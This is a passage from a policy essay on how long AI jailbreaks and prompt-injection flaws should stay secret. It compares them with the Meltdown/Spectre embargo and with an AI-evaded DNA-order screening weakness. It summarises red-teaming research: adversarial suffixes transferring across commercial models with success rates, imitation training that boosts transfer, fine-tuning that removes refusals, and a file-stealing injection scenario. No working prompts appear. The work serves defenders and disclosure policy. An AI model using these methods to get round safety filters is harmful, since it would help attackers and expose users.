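Policies that shorten the disclosure window once a flaw is being exploited usually don't distinguish between one attacker and thousands. This is often reasonable for ordinary software, because an attacker with one working exploit may be able to use it on every machine that has the flaw, and the owners of those machines can protect themselves once they know about the flaw.

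A jailbreak is different if the vendor has seen only one person use it. The vendor can suspend that person's account, and the method may still be unknown to everyone else. Publishing it a week later would give it to many more people, and ordinary users would have nothing to install. The reporter and vendor should instead warn other developers and the relevant authorities, add a filter and keep the working prompt secret for now.

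Once instructions for a jailbreak are circulating on public forums, or many unrelated accounts are using the same method, secrecy does much less good. The reporter can then publish enough detail for outside researchers to test other models and check the vendor's filter. The reporter still seldom has a reason to publish the dangerous answers the jailbreak produces, such as a recipe for a toxin, because researchers can test the filter without them.

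It can be hard to tell which situation applies. Only the vendor of a hosted model can search its logs for a method, and it has an interest in finding few cases. A reporter who agrees to extend the deadline because misuse seems rare should ask how far back the vendor searched and how many accounts it found. Nobody has complete logs for an open-weight model running on people's own computers, so a single confirmed misuse is more worrying there because the others can't be counted.

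Prompt injection is closer to ordinary software flaws in this respect. Even one confirmed attack through email shows that other users of the assistant may be at risk, and those users can disconnect their email while they wait for a fix. They should hear about the attack immediately, but without the text of the injection.

### Deadlines set by CISA

When CISA lists a flaw as exploited, it also sets a deadline for US federal civilian agencies to deal with it. The agencies had 14 days for Copy Fail but only three, from 17 to 20 August 2026, for CVE-2025-62593, the Ray flaw that attackers could reach through a browser. Saglam explains that a federal directive allows the shorter deadline for flaws CISA considers especially risky.

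These deadlines apply to software users and work best when there is an update to install. The Ray fix had been available for 264 days when CISA listed the flaw, so three days was demanding but achievable for an agency that knew where it was running Ray. An agency that uses a hosted chatbot has no update to install. The closest equivalent would be an order to disconnect the chatbot from sensitive data or stop using it, which the agency could do in three days even if the vendor needed months to retrain the model.

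## Long embargoes for processor flaws and DNA-order screening

Secrecy is easier to defend when nobody seems to be exploiting a flaw. In two such cases, groups kept flaws secret for much longer than 90 days while companies prepared defences. One group kept the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre secret for seven months in 2017. Another kept a weakness in the software that checks DNA orders secret for more than a year from October 2023. Both groups published once they had mitigations, without waiting for a root-cause fix.

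### Meltdown and Spectre

A modern processor saves time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. It discards the results of wrong guesses, but traces remain in its fast memory, and an attacker can use them to work out data that should be off limits. Meltdown exposed memory that the operating system protects, while Spectre made other programs leak their own data. Both flaws came from the design of the chips and had apparently existed since the 1990s (Dubois, 2018, *Anatomy of a Security Flaw Announcement*).

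Jann Horn of Project Zero emailed Intel, AMD and ARM about the flaws on 1 June 2017. MacRumors (2018) reports that the chip makers at first had the usual 90 days, which would have ended on 30 August. Google extended the deadline, and the details came out on 3 January 2018, 216 days after the email. Project Zero lists ten extensions in 2,103 cases, and this was the longest.

The likely reason is that so many companies had to act. Operating systems, browsers and cloud services all needed changes, and some of the defences did not exist yet. Google (2018) describes working with hardware and software makers across the industry to develop "novel mitigations". Project Zero nevertheless applies the same deadline to hardware as to software. It accepts that old designs and processes can make it very hard for hardware makers to patch quickly, but thinks the deadline has pushed them to invest more in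 security.

Horn left the chip makers to decide who else needed to know, and wrote in his email that Project Zero had told nobody else, not even the rest of Google. Project Zero wanted to avoid giving its own employer an unfair advantage. Matt Linton of Google's incident-response team said the chip makers missed that part of the email and assumed Google already knew, according to TechTarget's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018). They began telling companies such as Microsoft, but Linton's team heard nothing until mid-July, 45 days after the report.

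The US government waited much longer to be told. Intel warned some customers first, including Chinese technology companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Digital Trends' *Intel warned Chinese tech firms of security flaws before telling U.S. government*. Intel did not tell US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, until 3 January, after the press had published the story. Intel told lawmakers that hackers had not exploited the flaws, which is a good reason to withhold the details from the public but not from an agency whose job is to help others respond.

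The late notice also hampered CERT/CC, the university centre that often coordinates such cases. In a feature reposted on Juejin as *是什么使得 Spectre 漏洞被整整隐藏了 7 个月才被爆出*, its analyst Will Dormann said he "would have liked to have known". With more notice, the centre could have published accurate advice on the first day. Instead, it spent the following week testing patches and correcting its guidance.

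The companies had planned to publish on 9 January. But Linux developers work in public, and their patches led outsiders to suspect a security flaw. Willison (2018) quotes an observer who thought one change looked like a security patch "being readied under pressure from a deadline". The Register published the story on 2 January, and Google released its findings the next day because growing speculation had raised the risk of attacks. Public patches also undermined the Linux embargo in 2026, though that embargo lasted only hours.

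Independent discovery was also undermining the secrecy. Michael Schwarz and his colleagues found one of the flaws about six months after Horn's email, so a much longer embargo would have relied on every new finder agreeing to join it.

Still, the embargo lasted 216 of its planned 222 days. Companies used the time to prepare patches that would not disrupt their services, according to Flashpoint. The long wait was probably worthwhile, because ordinary users could have done little about the flaws before those patches existed.

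SlashGear's *Google Reveals CPU Security Flaw Meltdown And Spectre Details* explains that software patches could effectively block Meltdown but could stop only specific, known Spectre attacks. Someone might still find a new variation of Spectre, much as a reworded jailbreak can get past a filter.

Intel began selling processors with built-in protection against Meltdown in the second half of 2018, more than a year after Horn's report. Waiting for them would have roughly doubled the embargo without fixing the computers people already owned.

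### The weakness in DNA-order screening

Laboratories buy custom DNA from companies such as Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT). These companies check orders with software that looks for similarities to known toxins and pathogens. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that the software often failed to recognise it. They worked only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would be harmful.

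Horvitz and Wittmann had been preparing a case study for a workshop. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, a White House biosecurity official, advised them not to distribute their paper, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). They shared it with a few trusted contacts in government and industry, and set up a response team modelled on those that handle software flaws.

The team had to decide whom to tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the company and Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, agreed that they could tell anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours. This is a sensible rule, because telling such a person adds little risk and may gain the team a useful helper.

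Wittmann said in a Microsoft podcast that all the major screening platforms had an initial patch within one or two weeks. But the first study covered only versions of one toxin, ricin, and a patch that recognised those might have missed other toxins. The team therefore expanded its tests to 72 proteins and about 76,000 redesigned versions, and worked with four developers of screening software to improve the patches.

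Around July 2024, the team told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the DNA industry's main biosecurity body, about the flaw and where to get the updated software. A preprint made the general weakness public in December 2024, 13 or 14 months after the discovery. The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, 706 days after the date Horvitz gives in *The Paraphrase Project* for the first internal report.

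Before the updates, some tools missed every redesigned version of ricin, and one flagged only about 23% of the harmful variants in the wider test. After the updates, average detection rose to 72% of all variants, according to Ticong (2025) in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports 97% detection of the variants most likely to work like the original protein.

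The 97% figure is more useful than the 72%, which includes many designs that would probably do nothing. But the 97% relies on computer predictions of which proteins would work. It is also an average across several tools, so protection may be weaker at one company than at another. The updates make no difference at companies that don't screen orders, and Ticong reports that some still don't.

The updates are only mitigations, because the software still relies on resemblance to known proteins. Horvitz would like screening to judge what a sequence does instead of how it looks, but predicting the function of unfamiliar proteins is an unsolved problem. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who chairs the IGSC's board, wants someone to repeat the study every six months. The study's AI tools were already two years old when the paper came out.

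The team withheld the study until a patch caught most of the dangerous cases, then published it and reported how many the patch missed. If the team had waited for a complete fix, the study might still be secret. A vendor that has put a filter in front of a jailbroken model could likewise disclose the flaw once the filter catches most attacks, and report how many it misses.

### Giving the sensitive data to a third party

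The team spent much longer deciding what to publish than it had spent on the first patch. Wittmann said they wrote the paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent at least another year and a half working out how to release it. Some of the experts they consulted wanted everything published so that people could build better defences. Others thought even a small chance of helping someone make a biological weapon was too great.

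Leaving out the sensitive details did not work either. The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team had been trying to make the work hard to reproduce.

They solved this by giving the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that decides who may see it. The material is in three tiers:

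1. The redesigned protein sequences.
2. The sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software caught.
3. The code for repeating the work.

An applicant gives their identity, affiliation and reason for wanting the data, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved researchers sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. If the committee refuses, it lists its reasons, which the applicant can challenge. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and must pass the archive to another trusted organisation if it closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the archive permanently.

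Before restricting anything, the authors asked how much easier publication would make an attack, given what was already public. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author and technical lead at IBBIS, said this allowed them to publish more. As a result, the *Science* paper contains a lot of information that they had left out of the preprint. This is a better test than asking whether information is dangerous at all, because almost any useful account of a security flaw would count as dangerous.

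IBBIS is only partly the neutral third party that AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) calls it, since Alexanian helped write the paper and Microsoft funds the archive. There is no sign that this has affected any decision, but a researcher who suspects the published detection rates are too high would have to request the data from an organisation connected to the people who measured them. A committee with no ties to the authors would be more convincing as a neutral party.

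A similar archive could help with jailbreaks. A researcher could publish the general weakness and the attack's success rate, then leave the working prompts with an independent body that shares them with qualified testers. This would be a clear improvement on the private bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI, where the company whose model failed controls what anyone else learns. The main difficulty is that one careless tester could leak a prompt that works immediately, so the most dangerous prompts might need a stricter rule, such as letting testers run them on the archive's computers without seeing them.

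### What helped the embargoes last

Four conditions helped in both cases, although neither fully met all four. They apply only partly to a flaw in a popular hosted model.

| Condition | Meltdown and Spectre | DNA-order screening | A popular hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few parties | Three chip makers at first, later many software and cloud companies | Two DNA companies at first, then four software developers | One vendor can make the repair, but anyone with an account can find the flaw |
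| A coordinator | The chip makers, who overlooked Google | Microsoft, working with a response team | Usually the vendor itself |
| Work under way | Patches for operating systems and cloud services | Software updates tested on the same set of variants | A filter, or a training run that outsiders can't see |
| A planned end | 9 January 2018 | Wide adoption of the updates | Often none |

Fewer companies need to know about a flaw in a hosted model than about one in a processor or in DNA-order screening, which makes a long embargo easier to keep. But an embargo is harder to keep when many people are looking for the flaw, and far more people look for flaws in chatbots.

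Few people try to order dangerous DNA. In WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, Diggans said that Twist Bioscience had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. Popular chatbots have huge numbers of users, many of whom try to get round the safeguards for fun, research or profit. DNA companies also check who their customers are, so someone who keeps submitting suspicious orders takes a considerable risk, whereas someone testing jailbreaks can often open another account.

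This weakens the comparison with an argument in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (Millett, 2024). Piers Millett, who works at IBBIS, doubts that a countdown to publication suits a flaw that lets people get round DNA screening. Such a flaw may take longer to patch than an ordinary software bug, or have no patch at all, and could do far more harm. He adds that a few companies supply most custom DNA, which makes it easier to tell the right people privately. He expects this to change if more laboratories buy machines to make their own DNA.

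Millett's point about harm does apply to a jailbreak that reliably helps with biological weapons. The argument for keeping that jailbreak's working method secret is strong even if the model is popular.

Microsoft, which found the DNA flaw and coordinated its disclosure, did not sell the screening software, so it had little reason to hide how badly the software performed. An AI vendor coordinating the disclosure of its own flaw has a reason to delay. An outside coordinator such as CERT/CC could hold the report and check the vendor's progress, if someone reports the flaw to it at the start.

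Progress is also harder to see when a vendor is retraining a model. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, argue that an embargo matters only if people use it to fix problems. The DNA team could measure progress by running the same variants through each tool before and after an update. An AI vendor could similarly agree with the reporter on a fixed set of attacks and disclose each month how many still worked on the live product and on the model in training. If the numbers stopped falling, there would be little reason to continue the embargo.

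Trump and colleagues focus mainly on keeping powerful biological models from general release while defenders prepare. They recommend writing down at the start what evidence would end the restriction and who decides whether the developer has produced it. They consider 30 days a poor measure of whether biological defences are ready, and prefer an endpoint such as a completed audit or an updated screening protocol.

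This kind of endpoint suited the DNA case because the first patches took only weeks. An embargo for a model that may need several rounds of retraining would also need a final date. The processor companies had one, and it gave many competitors a reason to finish at about the same time.

### Who benefits from a long secret

Long embargoes favour those who are told about the flaws early. In 2017, large technology companies had months to prepare for Meltdown and Spectre, while smaller ones learned about the flaws from the news. Intel also released its Coffee Lake processors during the embargo. Customers who bought them could not know about the flaws, and Notebookcheck reported that some wondered whether Intel could have delayed the launch to fix the design.

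Project Zero shares some of these concerns, so by default it refuses to send its reports to other affected organisations and asks vendors not to do so unnecessarily. It has found that sharing a secret under embargo makes leaks more likely, slows patches and leads to inconsistent decisions about who is included. The processor embargo had at least two of these problems, since it leaked and the chip makers left out Google.

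The DNA project's organisers have a better answer to the objection than Intel did. They told the wider industry once they had a fix, and Diggans said the IGSC's members were grateful that the team had kept the flaw quiet until then. Researchers outside the original group can now apply for the data, and Alexanian said most people who belong to a recognised institution or have a good reason should be able to get it.

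That answer is convincing for DNA companies, which received the warning and the update together, but less so for independent researchers, who could not check the work or suggest better defences until the preprint came out. Consulting a few more outside experts might have improved the patches, but each one would have made a leak more likely.

AI companies may be tempted to limit early warnings to partners they already trust. Trump and colleagues give the example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic first offered its Mythos model to about 50 partners with large security teams and close ties to the company. Those partners reportedly found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, and Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Trump and colleagues warn that a similar group in biology would leave out hospitals, public-health laboratories and other institutions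 with knowledge the developer lacks.

The organisers of an embargo should therefore choose members by what they can do to reduce the risk, and include at least one body that has no product to protect. For a flaw in an AI model, that could be a government testing institute or CERT/CC. When the embargo ends, the organisers should publish who knew about the flaw, when each party learned of it and what each did about it. In the processor case, much of this became public only because members of Congress wrote to the companies.

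## When one flaw affects many developers' models

A jailbreak may work on models from half a dozen competing companies. Each fixes it at its own speed, if at all. Any single publication date will then leave some products unprotected and make users of others wait for news they could have had earlier.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

Researchers call it transfer when a flaw in one model also affects others. Developers train their models on similar text and teach them to refuse in similar ways, so the models often share weaknesses.

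*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that attacks developed on some models can work on other developers' models. The researchers used software to find strings of text that made small open-weight models comply with harmful requests, then added the strings to 388 such requests and sent them to commercial models. At least one string worked for 87% of the requests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 66% on Google's PaLM 2, 47% on GPT-4 and 2% on Anthropic's Claude 2. Without the strings, none of these models complied with more than 8% of the requests.

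The PaLM 2 figure slightly overstates the attack's success, because the researchers checked eight answers to each request and counted a success if any of them was harmful. They suspected that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models they had used to develop the strings, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Matt Fredrikson, one of the researchers, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* that they had not set out to attack commercial chatbots. They learned that the attack worked on ChatGPT when a colleague tried it while they were discussing their results.

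Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether similar models share jailbreaks. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on each of 20 open-weight models and collected ten answers to each prompt. To measure similarity, they compared which of 10,000 harmless prompts each model represented internally as most alike. Two models counted as similar if the results largely matched.

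A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the first model and if the second model was similar. Jailbreaks transferred well between all the most similar pairs of models, but also between some pairs that were not very similar. A reporter can therefore use similarity to decide which developers to warn first, but can't assume that a developer is unaffected because its model is different.

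Attackers can also create the similarity themselves. When Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, jailbreaks developed on the imitation worked better on the original. They tested this only on open-weight models. If it also works on commercial models, vendors will struggle to prevent it, because an attacker collecting harmless answers looks much like an ordinary customer.

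More recent attacks have reached higher rates. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports transfer rates of 76% on GPT-4o, 66% on o3-mini, 48% on o1-preview and 90% on DeepSeek's reasoning model. Vendors have since replaced these models, and some now put much stronger classifiers in front of the new ones, so the rates may be far lower today. Angell and colleagues also describe transfer as inconsistent, especially against models with heavy safety training.

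Models of different sizes can share a jailbreak. In an example from *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a prompt that software developed against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model also drew an unsafe answer from OPT-125m, a model about 560 times smaller. This is weak evidence, because OPT-125m was never trained to refuse.

A reporter who finds a jailbreak in one product should assume that it may work on others, but checking can be risky. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that promises not to sue security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. A coordinator with the developers' permission could test more safely.

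### Two warnings to several companies

Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing in July 2023. They do not say when, so it is unclear whether the companies had days or months of notice. They also do not mention warning the developers of the other open models they tested, such as Falcon and MPT.

They then published the research in full, including the code. Their reasons were that the method was simple, that similar ones had already appeared, and that any determined team could have discovered it. Many jailbreaks were already circulating, so they thought one more would add little harm for now.

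This was a reasonable decision in 2023. Zou and colleagues expected the companies to block the examples in the paper but doubted that anyone could adequately fix the underlying weakness, so waiting longer would probably not have produced a real fix. But the code let readers generate strings that the companies had not seen, and holding it back for a few weeks would have given the companies time to test their filters against such strings. The argument that publication adds little harm is also weaker for today's models, and Zou and colleagues expected the risk to grow as models began to act on their own.

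The dates are clearer in a more recent case. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, published on 25 April 2025, describes one jailbreak that worked on eight companies' chatbots and another that worked on seven of them, with almost the same wording each time.

| Vendor | Told about the jailbreaks | Days before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 |
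| Meta | 18 March | 38 |
| X, for Grok | 8 April | 17 |

The notice also lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected, but does not give the date Microsoft was told. Fifty days is close to the 45 that CERT/CC allowed in 2015. X had only a third of that time, perhaps because nobody had realised earlier that Grok was affected or had found the right contact. When all vendors share a publication date, a vendor that is told late has less time through no fault of its own.

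The notice also doesn't make clear which vendors fixed what. According to the notice, various vendors had replied and changed their services, but it prints only DeepSeek's reply and records no statement from the other six vendors in the table. DeepSeek called the first finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its architecture, and promised to keep improving its safeguards. The notice lists DeepSeek among the vendors affected by that jailbreak but later marks the company "Not Affected".

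CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low severity on its own, so publishing after seven weeks was reasonable. But the notice outlines how both methods work, which helps an attacker more than a user choosing a chatbot. The date and result of the last test on each service would have been more useful. The same information was missing after Whisper Leak, when some providers padded their traffic and others, still unnamed, refused.

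### Four vendors and one publication date

Suppose a prompt injection lets attackers steal files through four vendors' AI assistants. A reporter tells all four vendors on the same day. Vendor A needs 5 days to fix its product, B needs 20, C needs 90, and D needs 200 because it has to retrain its model. The table shows what happens if the reporter publishes the working attack as soon as one vendor finishes its fix.

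| Details published | Days users remain exposed to a public attack | Days users wait for the news after their own vendor's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | B 15, C 85, D 195 | None |
| Day 20 | C 70, D 180 | A 15 |
| Day 90 | D 110 | A 85, B 70 |
| Day 200 | None | A 195, B 180, C 110 |

Publishing on day 5 is too early, but waiting until day 200 also does harm. An attacker may have stolen files from A's users before the fix, and for more than six months those users would have no reason to check their accounts or change a password. D's users would go 200 days without knowing that they should disconnect their email.

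Even if someone else finds the flaw only once a year on average, it has a 58% chance of staying secret for 200 days. The risk of a leak from one of the four companies lowers that chance further.

Vendor A's fix could also reveal the flaw, which is why makers of conventional software often release their patches on the same day. The risk is smaller for a hosted assistant, so A should deploy its fix on day 5 and not announce it yet. Asking A to wait for the others would leave its users exposed for very little benefit.

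This works less well if part of the fix is visible, as OpenAI's padding against Whisper Leak was. If A has to change software on its users' computers, the reporter should warn the other three that they may have only days before someone works out the attack.

The best way to shorten the wait is to ask D for a stopgap that doesn't need retraining. D could probably add a filter, or stop its assistant from sending data to unfamiliar addresses, within a few weeks. The reporter could publish a general warning once all four companies had some protection, and the details on day 90. D would continue retraining, but the other companies' users wouldn't have to wait for it to finish before hearing about the flaw.

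The answer can be different for a jailbreak, because the people at risk are usually not the product's users. The danger of publishing then depends on how much each unfixed model can help an attacker. If D has the only model that can plan a serious cyberattack, publishing a working jailbreak on day 90 could be dangerous even though the other three vendors have fixed theirs. D's delay matters much less if its model is the weakest of the four.

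The Fable 5 case shows why it takes testing to know whether models share a flaw. The other models Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration, but that does not mean Fable 5's jailbreak worked on them. If a model does a task when simply asked, its developer has no jailbreak to fix, and keeping Fable 5's jailbreak secret does little to stop attackers from getting the same help.

### Copies that nobody can recall

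Suppose a fifth developer has the same flaw in an open-weight model, whose released copies it can't recall. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* criticised Meta for letting anyone download Llama 2, arguing that this left Meta unable to guard against malicious use. The exposure has no end date, so a reporter who promised to wait until every copy was safe would never publish.

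How long to wait depends on who runs the old copies. Companies that run an open-weight model for their customers can install the corrected version or add a filter, so a patch adoption period of about 30 days could protect many people. The reporter or developer should contact the largest of these companies directly, since the companies may not notice that a new version fixes a security problem.

An adoption period doesn't stop an attacker who runs the model privately. Such an attacker may not need a jailbreak, because further training can remove a model's refusals. Angell and colleagues had to include examples of refusals in their training data to keep this from happening by accident. Keeping a jailbreak secret therefore does little to prevent misuse of the open-weight model it was found in. The better reason to keep it secret is that it may also work on a more capable hosted model.

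Old copies are also useful for developing new attacks on hosted models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) calls this a major weakness because attackers can develop universal jailbreaks on open models and then use the same text on closed ones. The paper adds that no method can generate effective universal jailbreaks for large frontier models from the outside. That may have been true of automated methods, but people can also write jailbreaks by hand. The two in the CERT/CC notice were ordinary conversation and worked on at least seven companies' products.

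Some attacks on an open model do not threaten other models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* distinguishes attacks that change the model's input from attacks that interfere with its internal representations, and finds that the second kind does not transfer. If exploiting a flaw requires altering the model's internals, the reporter has less reason to warn the developers of hosted models urgently.

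A corrected open-weight model also reveals more about the flaw than a fix to a hosted model does. The changed weights are hard to interpret, but anyone can run the old and new versions side by side and look for requests that only the old one answers. The developer should tell the other affected vendors before it releases the new version and give them a week or two to add filters. A much longer delay would be hard to justify, because the companies running the old version need the correction too.

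### Who could coordinate the vendors

Vendors can't add filters for a flaw they haven't heard about. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same weakness. Private bounty agreements may also stop the reporter from telling anyone else.

Four arrangements could help. FLARE-AI is both a paper and a reporting system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have proposed an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports and pass them to every affected developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement for its members to share information. The US government has a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities under an executive order of 2 June 2026.

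| Arrangement | Deadline for vendors | Who could enforce one | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | None, but reporters can state when they plan to publish | Only the reporter, by publishing | Researchers tried prototypes on real flaws they had found earlier |
| Independent clearinghouse | A "limited embargo" of no stated length | The clearinghouse, through publicity | None, as it is still a proposal |
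| Frontier Model Forum agreement | None that Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention | Presumably the members themselves | No figures that they cite |
| US government clearinghouse | None that Anthropic mentions | Unclear | Anthropic has promised to take part |

FLARE-AI mainly saves reporters work. The 12 existing systems its developers surveyed had forms with 7 to 53 fields, and someone reporting a shared flaw might have to complete several of them. FLARE-AI requires six fields and produces a standard file, which the reporter can send to selected developers, coordinators and flaw databases at once. By default it stores nothing, so it does not create a central collection of unfixed flaws that someone could steal.

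FLARE-AI automatically suggests the developers of any model the reporter names, but the reporter may not know which other models have the flaw. The system's link to CERT/CC is therefore probably more important than the form. If a report describes a universal flaw, FLARE-AI starts CERT/CC's procedure for coordinating several vendors, and CERT/CC can look for affected vendors the reporter missed.

Reporters using FLARE-AI also state when they intend to publish. Among the 12 existing forms, only CERT/CC's and Google's included this question. If every vendor receives the same date on the same day, they all get the same amount of time before publication, whereas in 2025 X got 33 days less than its competitors. But FLARE-AI has no procedure of its own for publishing a flaw, and its developers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster handling. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who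 date its release to July 2026, consider it an early step that depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

A proposed clearinghouse for jailbreaks would accept reports all year, grade them against a common standard and notify governments as well as developers. After the embargo ended, it would help the reporter publish and would pay the reporter a bounty funded by the participating companies. It would also publish statistics on how long each developer took to fix the jailbreaks in its models.

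Those statistics could be the clearinghouse's most effective way to pressure vendors. It could reveal that a company had left a critical jailbreak open for 200 days, and it wouldn't have to describe the jailbreak. But the companies would be paying for the bounties, so one that disliked its figures could withdraw. The proposal also doesn't define a reasonable time to fix a flaw, and vendors A and D would disagree about that.

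A clearinghouse could also make it harder for companies to ignore reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that developers may avoid documenting risks because the records could be used to sue them for negligence. If an independent clearinghouse had recorded when it told a company about a flaw, the company would gain much less by not replying. Some companies might refuse to join because of those records.

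The Frontier Model Forum's members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already have an agreement, so a member that receives a jailbreak report could warn the others without waiting for a new institution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave urge the members to use the agreement more and to reveal how much they use it, which suggests that outsiders could not tell as of August 2026. Developers outside the forum would still need a separate warning.

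The role of the government's clearinghouse is the least clear. Anthropic promised to take part when it announced Fable 5's return, and separately promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. The separate promise and the clearinghouse's name both suggest that it may deal mainly with flaws in ordinary software. If it does accept jailbreaks, the government could in principle put more pressure on a slow vendor than a non-profit could, but Anthropic describes its own participation only as a commitment.

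For now, a reporter with a jailbreak that affects several companies should probably go to CERT/CC, directly or through FLARE-AI. For its 2025 notice, CERT/CC contacted at least seven competing vendors and published without waiting for all of them to answer, though the notice was inconsistent about who had fixed the problem. For a more dangerous jailbreak, CERT/CC could do the same but leave out the method and name the vendors whose products still failed its tests.

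## How the cases compare, and what a window costs reporter, vendor and public

Researchers have usually published flaws in AI products between seven weeks and about five months after reporting them, whether or not the vendor had a fix. The table counts days from the first report, except for Ray, where the count starts at publication. It gives a range where the public record gives only the month. A "no" in the last column means accounts of the case mention no attacks.

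| Case | Days to first mitigation | Days to root-cause fix | Days to publication | Exploitation known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from ChatGPT, 2023 | At most about 90 | None | 90 | No |
| Dropbox's variation on that attack, 2024 | 5 | None | 55 | No |
| Books extracted from four models, 2025 | None confirmed | None | 114–144 | No |
| Whisper Leak, 2025 | 32–91 (OpenAI and xAI) | None | 130–159 | No |
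| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | 90–150 | None | 131–161 | No |
| Claude Code, 2025 | 11 | None for prompt injection | 67–97 | No |
| Devin, 2025 | None confirmed | None | 122 | No |
| Two jailbreaks of many chatbots, 2025 | At most 50, for some vendors | None | 50 | No |
| Claude Fable 5 jailbreak, 2026 | About 1 (withdrawal), about 20 (classifier) | None | About 1, in outline | Disputed |
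| DNA-order screening, 2023 | About 7–14 | None | 401–431 (preprint), 706 (full study) | No |
| Ray's missing login, 2023 | 729 (optional login) | Login still off by default in August 2026 | 0 | Yes |

No vendor in the table is known to have removed the underlying weakness by the time of publication. The vendors differed in how quickly they deployed a first defence, but retraining explains little of that difference. Anthropic retrained a classifier for Fable 5 and had it running in about 20 days, while Microsoft took three to five months, mainly to change ordinary software around Copilot. Vendors tended to be quicker when one team could change one component, and slower when they had to find the right team, keep customers' software working or give up a feature.

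Publication dates depended more on custom than on progress toward a fix. Ahmed and colleagues took the book study's 90-day window from Project Zero's 2021 policy, which was written for software. Ray is the only case with confirmed attacks, but attacks on Ray may also be easier to confirm, because outsiders can scan the internet for Ray servers, while only the vendor can search a hosted model's logs. The table leaves out flaws that vendors fixed quietly or that reporters agreed never to publish, so it can't show how long a typical repair takes.

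### What each party wants

A reporter wants credit, which in research usually goes to whoever publishes first. Each extra month of secrecy gives someone else another month to publish first. Waiting also means unpaid work, because the reporter has to keep following up with the vendor and retest each attempted fix.

Reporters also want legal safety, which can conflict with publishing. Testing a jailbreak may break the vendor's usage policy, and a researcher who joins a private bounty gets permission and money in return for silence. Releasing the evidence can also be a legal problem. Ahmed and colleagues extracted copyrighted novels but released full comparisons with the original text only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are in the public domain.

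A vendor wants time to build and test a repair. A short window can force it to move engineers from other work or deploy a filter that blocks too many legitimate requests, and these measures hurt its customers too. But a vendor also wants to protect its reputation and limit its liability, which can give it a reason to keep the vulnerability secret even after the repair is ready.

Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling against OpenAI, which held that text memorised in a model's weights can be an infringing copy, as can the text the model outputs. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote. If it stands, a published extraction study could help a claimant in court, so a vendor might ask for more time before publication even if it has no repair under way. The reporter should ask what the vendor will do with the time and agree only if the answer is specific.

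The public wants both protection and enough information to choose between products or stop using one, and these can conflict. McDonald and Bar Or were particularly concerned about people in restrictive countries, where discussing some topics is risky. For them, a warning about Whisper Leak in June might have been more useful than padding in October.

Companies that defend their own systems need more detail than that. Willis conceded that Project Zero's 30-day adoption period would make it harder for them to assess their own risk, test whether a patch works, look for related flaws and write rules for detecting attacks. A company that builds a product on someone else's model has similar needs, although it can't repair the model.

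People at risk from memorised personal data or a cybersecurity jailbreak may never have used the product. They can't switch the model off, so they may want the flaw kept secret for longer than its users would. Usually only the reporter and the vendor negotiate the disclosure date, and neither represents these people, though a coordinator such as CERT/CC could.

### What economists have found about deadlines

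The economic case for deadlines starts with the vendor's incentives. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a body acting for the public, which decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and a vendor, which decides when to release a patch. The vendor pays for the patch but bears only part of its customers' losses from attacks, so it typically takes longer to release one than would be best for society.

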